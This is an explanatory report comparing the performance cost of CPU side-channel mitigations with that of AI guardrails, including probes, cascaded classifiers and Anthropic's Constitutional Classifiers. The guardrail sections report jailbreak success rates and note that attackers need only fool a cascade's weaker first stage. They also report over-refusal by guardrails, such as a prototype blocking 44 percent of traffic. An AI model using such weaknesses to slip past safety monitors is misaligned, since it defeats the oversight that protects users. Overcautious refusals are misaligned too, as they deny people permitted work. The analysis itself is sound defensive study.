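Retpoline takes extra time because the processor guesses wrong on every protected branch. On a Broadwell server chip from 2014, Behrens measured 16 clock cycles for an ordinary indirect branch. Retpoline added 28 cycles and IBRS added 32, so retpoline was only 4 cycles faster on the branch itself. On a Skylake laptop chip, it was slightly slower than IBRS. Retpoline saved much more time on entry to the kernel because, unlike IBRS, it doesn't have to change a processor setting there. This is why it did so much better than IBRS in Open Telekom Cloud's test of system calls.

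Turner also suggests a way to recover some of the lost time. If a jump nearly always goes to the same place, the compiler can insert code that checks for that destination and jumps there directly, using retpoline only for other destinations.

The technique depends on details of the hardware. The private buffer holds a fixed number of addresses, and if the buffer runs out, the processor may turn to a predictor that the attacker has trained. Linux therefore refills the buffer when it switches between programs. The refill took 40 to 130 cycles on the chips Behrens tested, compared with several thousand for the switch itself. Intel's *Retpoline* calls the method a hybrid because some processor models also need new microcode to make their predictions regular enough. In February 2018, cyber.wtf's *In debt to Retpoline* raised the problem of technical debt, because once retpoline was in wide use,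 chip designers would have to take it into account in later processors.

### Protection built into new chips

Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek (2022; also in Behrens's thesis) studied how the slowdown changed across chip generations in *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*. They tested five Intel and three AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. Three of the designs predated the discovery of Spectre, and the rest had some protection built in.

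They chose programs that cross different security boundaries. LEBench repeats basic operating-system tasks, such as reading files and starting programs, and Octane 2 runs demanding JavaScript in the Firefox browser. They also ran LEBench inside a virtual machine and tested file operations on a virtual machine's emulated disk. Finally, they ran three calculation-heavy programs from the PARSEC suite that seldom cross any boundary.

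To measure how much each protection slowed a machine, the researchers started with Linux's defaults and used start-up options to turn the protections off one after another. The speed gained at each step was that protection's share of the slowdown. They controlled Firefox's own protections through the browser's settings. At first, identical runs often differed by as much as the effects they wanted to measure, so they repeated each test until the margin of error was small enough. Because the chips also differed in clock speed, number of cores and much else, the researchers mainly compared results from the same machine under different settings.

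On LEBench, the slowdown fell from over 30 percent on older Intel chips to under 3 percent on the newest. The table shows the extra clock cycles Behrens measured on three Intel server chips.

| Operation | Broadwell (2014) | Cascade Lake (2019) | Ice Lake Server (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching page tables, against Meltdown | 206 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Clearing buffers, against MDS | 610 | 458 | Not needed |
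| Retpoline, per indirect branch | 28 | 49 | 50 |
| IBRS, per indirect branch | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| IBPB barrier between programs | 5,573 | 340 | 836 |

Performance improved mostly because new chips no longer needed the slowest protections. The protections themselves, apart from the IBPB barrier, did not become much faster. On the older Intel chips, page-table isolation alone slowed LEBench by around 10 percent, and clearing buffers was the other large source of slowdown. On the newest chips, all the slowdown that Behrens could measure came from protection against Spectre variant 2.

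Cascade Lake and later Intel chips have an enhanced version of IBRS, which the kernel turns on once at start-up. The processor then keeps predictions learned in ordinary programs separate from those learned in the kernel, and it can still predict within each. Linux had adopted retpoline, a software protection, in place of the slow original IBRS, but it uses the faster enhanced version where it is available. Enhanced IBRS still adds some delay. Behrens found that about one kernel entry in every 8 to 20 took an extra 210 cycles, or roughly 10 to 26 cycles per entry on average.

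On the JavaScript benchmark Octane 2, by contrast, the slowdown stayed between 15 and 25 percent across the generations, because it came mostly from protections against two flaws that new chips had not fixed, Spectre variant 1 and speculative store bypass. To protect against variant 1, Firefox adds an instruction before every array access that replaces an out-of-range position with zero. The instruction itself is quick, but the processor cannot start fetching the data until it has the array's length, which slowed the benchmark by about 4 percent. A similar check on the types of objects slowed it by about 6 percent. Much of the rest came from SSBD, the processor mode that blocks speculative store bypass. Octane is a heavy test, and someone reading a news page would probably see a much smaller slowdown.

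The other tests showed little slowdown on any chip. Turning on the host's protections changed LEBench results inside a virtual machine by no more than 3 percent. The emulated disk had a median slowdown under 2 percent, and the performance of calculation-heavy programs usually differed by less than half a percent.

New chips help only people who buy them. For older machines, Behrens designed Ward, a research kernel that handles many system calls without making other programs' data accessible, so it can skip several protections on those calls. On a Broadwell chip, checking a project's status in the version-control program Git took 11.2 percent longer with Ward's protections and 24.6 percent longer with the standard ones. HyperClear, Microsoft's hypervisor design, gains speed in a similar way, but rebuilding a general-purpose kernel around the idea takes much more work than adding a fix.

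### Protecting only the programs at risk

Developers can avoid large slowdowns by applying a protection to fewer programs, as Linux did with SSBD. Until version 5.16, Linux turned SSBD on automatically only for sandboxed programs. When Behrens forced it on for the three PARSEC programs, it slowed one of them by up to 34 percent, and the slowdown tended to be worse on newer chips. Linux's default protections together slowed that same program by well under 1 percent.

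Firefox had not asked for SSBD itself, so it lost the protection on systems with the new default when Linux 5.16 arrived in January 2022. That would have removed a good part of the 20 percent slowdown on the Octane benchmark. The improvement would have come from the developers' decision that a browser could do without SSBD, since nobody had reduced SSBD's overhead. Behrens thought Firefox might never have needed it.

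Developers had narrowed STIBP in the same way in 2018. In both cases the protection remained available as an option, but most programs ran without it. Narrowing is safer when developers can identify exactly what is vulnerable, as they could with one of the 2025 flaws.

### No off switch

Windows lets administrators turn off its protection against Meltdown and Spectre variant 2, but not the one against variant 1. Few people have much reason to turn off the variant 1 protection. On Linux, Behrens could not measure any effect of the variant 1 protections on LEBench performance, and the Windows ones probably add little delay too. Linux kernel developers add these protections by hand at the places in the code that an attacker could exploit, so a switch would require either a second version of that code or another check each time it runs.

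Users cannot turn off Linux's page-table change against L1TF, and it adds almost no overhead. The most complete version of this approach is a chip that is immune to Meltdown, which has no separate protection for its owner to remove.

In these cases, the protection probably had no off switch because it caused little slowdown, and the missing switch is a weaker explanation for why the protection stayed on. Downfall differs because Microsoft withdrew the off switch even though the slowdown may have been substantial. Owners of affected desktops had to accept the slowdown or avoid the fix. Removing a switch can therefore keep a protection on despite a large slowdown, but some owners may put off updates and miss other fixes as well.

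### Did the flaws of 2025 and 2026 bring the cost back?

Behrens was optimistic at the end of the study because the flaws discovered after 2018 had either disappeared quickly from new chips or been fixable with little loss of speed. Several later attacks tested that view by getting around the hardware protections themselves.

Enhanced IBRS stops a program from training the kernel's predictions, but *Training Solo*, published by the research group VUSec in May 2025, showed ways to make the kernel's own code do the training. One of them exploited a hardware flaw called Indirect Target Selection (ITS) to read kernel memory at up to 17 kilobytes a second. ITS affects several Intel generations with enhanced IBRS, including Cascade Lake and Ice Lake, on which Behrens had found large improvements.

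The Linux kernel documentation page *Indirect Target Selection (ITS)* explains that a jump or return is vulnerable only if its last byte lies in the lower half of a cache line, the block of memory that a cache stores as a unit. The kernel moves only the vulnerable ones to safe positions, using the hooks it already had for retpoline, and leaves safe jumps as ordinary jumps. The protection is on by default, but an administrator can turn it off or limit it to machines where a virtual machine could attack its host.

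*x86/its* (kernel test robot, 2025) reports a performance loss of 1.2 percent in a file-system test on Cascade Lake and 1.8 percent in a network test on Ice Lake. The kernel test robot is an automated service that tests changes to Linux. It reports tests in which it detects a change, so typical programs probably lost less.

Another flaw announced that month affected all Intel processors with enhanced IBRS. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi's *Branch Privilege Injection* found that the predictor updates its records with a delay, so a program that switches to the kernel at the right moment can get its own training recorded as the kernel's. Intel's microcode fix slowed an Alder Lake chip by up to 2.7 percent, according to the researchers' measurements quoted in HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports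 that the effect on standard benchmarks was within normal variation between runs. Both can be true because the 2.7 percent is the worst result from a suite that tests small operating-system tasks.

The researchers also tried software fixes, which added between 1.6 and 8.3 percent overhead. According to CyberInsider, the highest figure was for retpoline combined with an additional processor control. Retpoline was the lower-overhead option in 2018 but probably the higher-overhead one seven years later, although the figures come from different chips, with the 8.3 percent measured on a Rocket Lake and the 2.7 percent on an Alder Lake.

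The fix for VMSCAPE, an attack from September 2025, added more overhead. A hypervisor often hands some tasks, such as emulating a disk, to an ordinary program on the host. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich attacked that program from inside a virtual machine and extracted a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes. Linux developers responded by using the IBPB barrier to flush the branch predictor after a virtual machine runs and before the host program runs.

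TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* reports that the researchers found negligible overhead. Gupta (2025), in *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, got a less comfortable result on a recent Intel server chip. Gupta, an Intel engineer, measured network transfers between a virtual machine and its host:

| How the host handled the network | Worst loss with the full flush | Worst loss with the lighter method |
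|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary program | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| Through a network bridge | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| In the kernel (vhost) | 4.3% | 2.2% |

The lighter method clears only the processor's record of recent branches, which is enough on Alder Lake and newer chips. Gupta proposed using it there instead of the flush. The largest performance losses shrank a great deal, but the results are noisy. One test ran 3.5 percent faster with the full flush than with no protection, and the lighter method did worse than the flush in a few tests. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) had already recommended different fixes for different processor families, partly for speed.

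For complete protection against VMSCAPE with SMT on, Linux kernel documentation recommends STIBP, but the kernel only prints a warning if STIBP is off. It prints no warning on chips with enhanced IBRS, because they already provide the equivalent of STIBP in hardware. Owners of older chips still have to decide whether to turn on STIBP, roughly the choice they had in 2018.

AMD's chips had largely avoided the high-overhead protections, but Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors now need buffer clearing too, according to a vulnerability list on git.foo.li, a personal code site. The list gives only a vague rating of the effect on performance, "low to medium". On Behrens's older Intel chips, each buffer clear took around 500 cycles, enough to noticeably slow a busy server.

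In August 2026, two MIT researchers, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan, attacked Safe-RET, a Linux protection for function returns on AMD processors. Their program timed an interrupt to arrive after the processor had cleaned up its predictions but before the kernel used them, The Hacker News (2026) reports. On a Zen 2 machine with all the default variant 2 protections on, it read about five bytes of kernel memory a second. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, although the researchers demonstrated the attack only on Zen 1 and Zen 2. According to The Hacker News, Linux's patch makes the kernel continue after such an interrupt as if the protective sequence had finished. This should slow the system very little, because it adds work when the kernel handles interrupts and not at every return.

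Except for the VMSCAPE flush, the fixes that Linux and Intel adopted for these flaws each reduced measured performance by less than 3 percent. The losses can add up on a machine that needs several fixes, but there is no sign in these figures of a return to the 30 percent losses on older Intel chips. The flaws mattered more because they showed that a hardware fix may not be final.

### Cost or inertia?

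Perhaps the protections stayed on only because people seldom change a default. In that case, expensive protections that started on should have lasted as well as cheap ones. Linux offers a rough comparison, since developers turned all of these on without asking the owner:

| Protection | Highest slowdown reported | What happened to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel protection against Spectre variant 1 | None measurable on LEBench | Stayed on |
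| Fix for ITS | 1.8% | Stayed on |
| SSBD for sandboxed programs | 34% | Developers withdrew it in version 5.16 |
| STIBP for nearly all programs | About 50% | Developers withdrew it within weeks |

Canonical followed the same pattern when it dropped the Spectre protections that slowed Intel's graphics software. Some protections never became defaults because of their performance overhead. The abstract of *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, described complete protection for virtual machines, with frequent flushing and pauses on neighbouring threads, as having an "unacceptable" overhead in realistic use.

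Linux still turns on page-table isolation by default on older Intel chips, even though it slowed them significantly. Developers had better reasons to accept this slowdown than the one from STIBP, because Meltdown was a much more practical attack than the one STIBP prevents and no fix with less slowdown existed for those chips. They weighed the slowdown against the danger of the attack and any other protection already in place.

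Inertia still played a part. SSBD stayed on for sandboxed programs for a year after Arcangeli proposed dropping it, and for longer on older Ubuntu releases. All these decisions also came from developers, who watch benchmarks closely. An administrator who has never looked at the settings leaves protections on however much they slow the machine. A survey showing that administrators switch protections off less often on newer chips, where doing so gains less speed, would be much better evidence that a small slowdown also influences machine owners.

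## What a guardrail adds to an AI request

A program has to wait for every processor protection that acts when the program enters the kernel. An AI service, by contrast, can often run a guardrail while the model is working on the same request. A guardrail run this way can use a lot of computing without making the user wait, but even one that uses very little can cause a delay if it has to finish before any output appears.

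### From request to release

A language model answers in two stages. It reads the whole request and produces the first token of the answer, then writes the rest one token at a time at a fairly steady pace. If the first token takes *F* seconds and each later one takes *d* seconds, an answer of *N* tokens takes

*T = F + (N − 1) × d*

An input check runs before the model generates its answer or at the same time. An output check can read the answer once it is finished or in blocks while the model is still writing, and the service then releases the text the check has allowed.

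*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also describes checks that use signals from inside the model. These checks can start as soon as the model has read the request.

The table shows how long the user waits under each arrangement if a check takes *c* seconds and the service holds text back in blocks of *B* tokens. The example keeps the 100 ms first token and the 25 ms check from the speed-ranking example, but the model writes 1,000 more tokens after the first at 20 ms each, which takes 20 seconds. Each check runs on its own hardware, and a block is 50 tokens.

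| Arrangement | Wait for first text | Example | Wait for whole answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | *F* | 0.100 s | *T* | 20.100 s |
| Input check runs first | *F + c* | 0.125 s | *T + c* | 20.125 s |
| Input check runs alongside | Larger of *F* and *c* | 0.100 s | *T* | 20.100 s |
| Output check on whole answer | *T + c* | 20.125 s | *T + c* | 20.125 s |
| Output check on blocks | *F + (B − 1) × d + c* | 1.105 s | *T + c* | 20.125 s |

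With this longer answer, an input check that runs before the model adds about 0.1 percent to the total time but 25 percent to the wait for the first text. Running the check alongside the model avoids the delay only if the check finishes before the first token is ready. If the check took 300 ms, the service would have to hold the text back for 200 ms or show it before the check finishes.

When an output check runs on the whole answer, the 25 ms it adds hardly matters. The user notices the 20 seconds without any text, which a measurement of total time would not show.

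Checking in blocks of 50 tokens is a compromise. The service holds the first token until the model has written the whole block, which takes about a second. After that, text arrives in bursts about a second apart, and the last burst is only 25 ms late because the earlier checks ran while the model was writing. This works as long as each check takes less time than writing a block. Blocks of ten tokens would cut the initial wait to about 0.2 seconds but require five times as many checks, each with less new text to judge.

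A service can also show text immediately and check it afterwards, an option Microsoft gives its Azure customers. The guardrail then adds no wait, but users may read text before the filter withdraws it.

### How much computing the checks use

Computing has a separate formula:

*computing overhead = computing for the checks ÷ computing for the main model*

Multiplying the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) used for each token by the number of tokens the model reads and writes gives a rough estimate of either quantity. Suppose the main model uses 30 billion parameters per token, reads a 1,000-token request and writes a 1,000-token answer. A guardrail that uses 3 billion parameters per token reads the request before the model starts, then reads the request and answer together at the end. The main model handles 2,000 tokens and the guardrail 3,000, so the overhead is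 (3 × 3,000) ÷ (30 × 2,000), or 15 percent. Two checks of 25 ms would delay the whole answer by only 0.25 percent. The guardrail's share of machine time would probably be lower than 15 percent, since chips process input more efficiently than they generate output.

The overhead can vary greatly with the design of the output check. If the guardrail checked the answer in 20 blocks and reread everything each time, it would process 31,500 tokens, for an overhead of about 158 percent. If it reused its computation from earlier blocks, the overhead would fall back to about 15 percent.

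In this example, the input check uses 5 percent as much computing as the main model. If it runs first, it saves more computing than it uses once it blocks more than 5 percent of requests. A service that receives few bad requests will use more computing with the check than without it.

### No added delay, but more hardware

Min and colleagues measured guardrails that added no delay. They used homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a model on encrypted requests that it cannot read. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ran on one NVIDIA H200 GPU, and the guardrail ran on a second. Each check began while the model was reading the request or just afterwards, and ended before the model finished its 200-token answer. The table shows how much GPU memory three guardrails added and how often attacks still got a harmful answer, averaged over six kinds of attack.

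| Guardrail | Added delay | Extra GPU memory | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard, run separately | None | About 140 GiB | 7.1% |
| GradSafe | None | About 110 GiB | 10.8% |
| JBShield | None | About 5 GiB | 11.0% |

The guardrail that used the least memory gave no measurable protection in this test, and GradSafe gave very little despite using 110 GiB. Min and colleagues also found a way to run Llama Guard inside the same encrypted data as the main model, with no added delay or memory. But the server could then handle only eight requests at once instead of 16, so a company using that method would need twice as many machines for the same traffic.

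The memory figures do not apply to ordinary services, because encrypted computing needs far more memory. Llama Guard has 8 billion parameters, which normally take up about 16 GB at two bytes each. The checks added no delay because the user received nothing until the whole answer was ready, which gave each check the entire writing time to finish. In a chatbot that shows text as the model writes it, an input check would add delay unless it finished within the first-token time.

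### A quick check before and after the answer

*Persona Guardrail* describes a guardrail that protects customer-facing agents at the ride-hailing company Uber. Its input check must allow a request before the agent starts, and its output check must allow the answer before the user sees it, so both checks add to the wait.

Uber tested the check on a single accelerator (a chip for running AI models) at 5 to 50 calls a second. The median call took 19 to 25 ms, so the two checks add roughly 40 to 50 ms to a typical request. One call in ten took longer than about 60 ms, and at the heaviest load one in a hundred took longer than 104 ms. These times exclude delays from the network and the rest of the application.

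The check is quick partly because the model outputs only one token, for either allow or block. About 93 percent of the text it reads is instructions shared between calls, so it can reuse earlier processing of them. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The same model had a median time of 95 ms in an earlier test, when Uber was choosing a model, so the delay depends heavily on how a company sets up and runs the check. Uber also tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they couldn't reliably meet its 100 ms limit because requests had to go to outside servers.

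Uber keeps its checks fast partly by limiting how much text each one may read. It rejects anything longer without running the model on it. In production, 2.1 percent of prompts exceeded the limit.

### A check on every token

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, tested a guardrail that holds each token until it has checked it. The model waits for the check before it continues, so the cost grows with the length of the answer:

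*time for whole answer = T + N × c*

The test ran the model Qwen3-8B on one NVIDIA A800 GPU, one request at a time, with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. The check added about 2.3 ms per token, which increased the total time from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, or 12.36 percent. Nothing ran in parallel, so the percentage could be rather different for a busy service that handles many requests together.

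The first token took 127.2 ms instead of 103.5 ms. This increase of almost 24 ms is ten times the average increase per token, probably because the guardrail reads the model's internal signals for a token, which the model produces only when it processes that token to write the next one. The first token therefore has to wait for another model step, which takes about 19 ms, and for the check itself. The model would have run nearly all these extra steps anyway, so they add very little to the total.

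This increase was about the same for every prompt length Wei and colleagues tried, but the percentage varied widely, so a company could truthfully advertise very different figures for the same guardrail. With a 128-token prompt, the first-token time rose from 24.7 to 46.3 ms, or 87 percent. With 2,048 tokens, it rose from 202.8 to 228.3 ms, or 13 percent.

Checking every token still lets some harmful text through. In one example, a user asked for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight. The guardrail stopped the answer at token 105, after the user had received four suggestions. Each token looked acceptable when the service released it, and the risk score rose only as the taunts accumulated. Holding the text back in blocks of 50 tokens would probably have helped little, because the service would have released the first two blocks before the score crossed the threshold.

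### Guardrails that reason first

Uber's guardrail is fast because it outputs its verdict straight away. Other guardrails first generate their reasoning, one token at a time. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one that generates an argument that a prompt is harmless, then an argument that it is harmful, and then compares the two. It can use up to 24 tokens for each argument and 40 for the comparison.

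Even these few words of reasoning made the check about ten times slower. On one NVIDIA H100 GPU, it took an average of 0.664 seconds per prompt over 500 prompts, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guardrail without reasoning. A company that ran its checks the same way would need about ten GPUs for traffic that one could handle without the reasoning.

Islam and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, which used eight A100 GPUs. Unrestricted reasoning added 170.7 percent to a guardrail's latency, and limiting the reasoning to one sentence reduced this to 34.9 percent. Both percentages are relative to a guardrail's latency, so they greatly overstate the effect on a whole request. In the example, the 25 ms input check would take about 68 ms with unrestricted reasoning and 34 ms with one sentence. If the check ran first, the slower version would add only about 0.3 percent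 to the 20-second answer, but it would lengthen the wait for the first text by 68 percent.

Reasoning does not always improve the verdicts. Islam and colleagues trained several versions on the same data and scored them out of 100, with deductions for both missed dangers and false alarms. In one test, the version without reasoning scored 83.9. Adding the two arguments with ordinary training lowered the score to 77.8, and a new training method raised it to 87.1. In another test, the version without reasoning scored 71.9, higher than the full method's 68.8.

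A larger guardrail may not help much either. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares two reasoning models that the company released for sorting content under a written policy. The larger model, with about six times as many parameters, got 46.3 percent of cases right in an internal test that required applying several policies without a mistake. The smaller got 43.6 percent, and it did slightly better than the larger model on a public set of chatbot conversations.

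### Why agents multiply the cost

A guardrail that checks an agent's actions lengthens the task each time it runs:

*added time per task = number of checks × time per check*

These checks are hard to run in parallel with the agent, because the agent may be unable to undo an action and often needs the action's result before choosing the next step.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks such as managing email and booking travel. Its guardrail has 4 billion parameters and writes a short explanation with its verdict, about 195 tokens in all. Each check took 600 ms, and the average task needed 4.22 checks, so the guardrail ran for 2.53 seconds per task. That was 7.24 percent of the total task time, which implies a total of about 35 seconds. The guardrail therefore added about 7.8 percent to the time a task takes without it. The paper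 does not name the hardware used for the timing. The guardrail reduced the share of successful attacks from 25.1 to 1.2 percent, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

The overhead is this low because the agent itself takes about eight seconds for each action checked. If a faster model halved that time and the guardrail stayed the same, the overhead would double to almost 16 percent. In either case, the checks would add 30 seconds to a task with 50 actions.

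A guardrail's mistakes can add further delay. When StepGuard blocks an action, the agent receives a message to reconsider and may try another action that also needs checking. A rival guardrail, ShieldAgent, took about 900 ms per check and ran 5.86 times per task, accounting for 12.04 percent of the task time. In a separate test, it wrongly flagged more than half of the safe actions, which probably explains why it ran more often than StepGuard on the same tasks.

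Each check also reads more text than the one before. StepGuard reads the user's request, the list of tools and everything the agent has done so far. If every action adds 1,000 tokens to this history, a guardrail that rereads it all at each check will have read about 1.3 million tokens by the fiftieth, although the history is only 50,000 tokens long. The agent's own model processes the same growing history, so the guardrail's percentage overhead doesn't necessarily rise as fast as the total computation. Both can avoid much of this computation by storing and reusing their work on text they have already read.

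Uber avoids this growth by checking only the user's request and the final answer. It runs two checks however many actions the agent takes, but the guardrail cannot stop a harmful action in between. A company that wants to stop such actions has to make each check use less time and computing or decide which actions to leave unchecked.

### OpenAI's 16 percent

AI companies rarely publish how much computing their guardrails use, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of total compute in some of the company's recent launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning, the checks added up to about 19 percent (16 ÷ 84) to the compute used for everything else, and without them the same machines could have handled up to that much more work.

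The computing goes to an internal OpenAI model called Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy along with the content and works out whether the content breaks it. An ordinary classifier infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples, and OpenAI has to retrain it whenever the policy changes. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can change the policy while the product is running.

OpenAI often launches a product with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of computing, so that Safety Reasoner can apply them carefully. It then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the product and where the risks are. It makes sense to use the most computing on checks at launch, when the company knows least about those risks. The stricter policies probably cause more false refusals for early users.

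OpenAI also limits how often Safety Reasoner runs. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the content for it to review. It sometimes runs while the user is already receiving the answer, and OpenAI can step in if it finds something unsafe. For images and videos from Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks the output in stages and can block it in real time.

The 16 percent is therefore hard to convert into a delay, because OpenAI does not say how much of that computing, if any, kept users waiting. It also does not name the launches or define "total compute", which could cover one product or several. The figure is the highest in a range, so a typical launch may have used much less. But it seems to cover only the reasoning model, in which case the small classifiers would add to it.

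OpenAI gives no figures for the period after the adjustments. A looser policy does not by itself save computing, because Safety Reasoner must still read the same content. OpenAI would save more by sending the model less content or shortening its reasoning, but it does not say whether it did either. When Linux developers narrowed STIBP in 2018, anyone could read the new code and measure the speed it recovered. Without that kind of access to Safety Reasoner, outsiders cannot tell how much protection, if any, OpenAI gave up after a launch or how much computing it saved.

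## How staged checks and probes cut the cost

OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reads. This is an example of a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and one that needs more checks only what the first flags. Anthropic and Google also use cascades, and Anthropic has published enough figures to show how much compute a cascade can save.

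### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let *c₁* be the cost of the first stage and *c₂* the cost of the second, both as a percentage of the main model's computing. If the first stage escalates a share *p* of the traffic to the second, then

*cost = c₁ + p × c₂*

Suppose the first stage adds 1 percent to computing, the second adds 24 percent for the traffic it checks, and 5 percent of traffic reaches the second. The total added is 1 + 0.05 × 24, or 2.2 percent. Running the second-stage classifier on all traffic would add 24 percent.

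The saving shrinks as *p* rises. The cascade adds 5.8 percent to computing if a fifth of the traffic goes on to the second stage and 13 percent if half does. When *p* is above about 96 percent, the cascade uses more computing than the second stage would alone. A company can raise *p* deliberately by setting the first stage to escalate more readily, but a change in customers can also raise it. For example, a filter that escalates anything about biology will pass on little of a general chatbot's traffic but nearly all of a biology department's.

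Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, because each one adds some computing and a short delay but does not by itself cause a refusal. Misses are more serious, because the second stage never receives those requests. If the first stage catches 98 percent of harmful requests and the second catches 95 percent of those it receives, the cascade catches about 93 percent. Even a perfect second stage could not raise that above 98 percent. An attacker therefore has to fool only the weaker model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out this danger in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, their study of low-compute monitors at Anthropic.

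### Reusing the model's own work

As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to work out the next token, and most are normally not needed after that. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the text seems. This adds very little computation because the main model has already done the much larger job of interpreting the text.

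In Anthropic's example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a linear probe that uses all the activations needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes needed about a million times less computation than medium-sized language models that did the same job about as well.

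In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested how much such savings reduce accuracy. They trained several classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about biological weapons. Their test set included about 2,500 prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier guardrail. The better probes did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2 percent as much computing as the main model.

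The researchers also tried retraining only the model's last layer as a classifier, so that it reused the computation of all the earlier layers. This did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25 percent as much computing as the main model. Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret, so the researchers give only illustrative figures for the computing their own methods add, 0.1 percent for the probe and 4.25 percent for the retrained layer.

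The simplest probe worked poorly on long prompts. It averaged its scores over the whole text, so one dangerous paragraph barely changed the average. The researchers got better results with a running average that gives recent tokens the most weight, taking its highest value as the final score.

They then put the low-compute classifiers in front of a full-size one. The best of these cascades used less than a tenth of the computation needed to run the full-size classifier on everything, without a significant loss of accuracy. Some did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes and the first screened out some false alarms. But nobody had attacked these probes directly. The people who wrote the hostile prompts did not know about them and were targeting different models. Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might do worse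 under direct attack, partly because they depend on the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

Only someone with access to a model's activations can run a probe, such as the model's developer or anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. A business that uses a model through a provider's programming interface normally has to add a separate classifier or rely on the provider's checks. The developer also has to train a new probe for each model, because activations differ between models.

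### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's 2024 prototype needed a lot of computing because its classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. Anthropic had set them to favour protection, and they refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai. For the version it published in early 2025, Anthropic switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, adjusted the thresholds and wrote a much longer description of what users are allowed to ask. The output classifier scored the answer after every token, so the service could show text as Claude wrote it and stop the answer partway.

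In an automated test of the new version, Anthropic ran 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing cost. Anthropic estimated this by applying a price per token to a random sample of real queries, so the figure doesn't measure how long users waited. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, which is too few for the increase to be statistically significant.

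Anthropic called this a "moderate" overhead and presented the system as practical to deploy. But a year later, its researchers wrote that the computing overhead and the refusals had limited the system's "deployment viability". A company that ran such classifiers on all its traffic would need almost 24 extra machines for every 100.

### The 2026 redesign

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which compares four designs. The first re-creates the 2025 system, which testers had found easier to get past because its two classifiers checked the question and the answer separately. The second replaces both with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. This design was harder to break but needed 50 percent more computing, because a larger model processed the answers. The third is a cascade of two exchange classifiers, and the fourth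 uses a probe as the first stage.

| Design | Computing overhead (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The two-stage cascade needed less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computing, partly because of staging and partly because a newer model and more efficient software had already cut the second stage's computing to a third. The cascade's first stage used about a third as much computing as its second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. With the second stage's computing set to 1, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that, the same share that Anthropic reports.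 The probe replaced this first stage, which checked all traffic.

In the production version, the probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing, averaging over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55 percent and the classifier at 45 percent. Anthropic found that a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do, so combining them improves accuracy. If the first stage adds almost no computation, 5.5 percent of exchanges are escalated, and the second stage has an overhead of 24 percent, the formula gives a total overhead of about 1.3 percent.

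Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the cost at about 1 percent. The paper says the system is 40 times cheaper. These figures have different baselines:

- "40 times" compares the production version with the exchange classifier, the most expensive design in the table (150 ÷ 3.5 is about 43).
- Compared with the two-stage cascade, the production version is about 8 times cheaper.
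- Compared with the last generation, it is about 29 times cheaper.
- "About 1 percent" is the extra computing as a share of what the main model uses, if the system guards Claude Opus 4.0.

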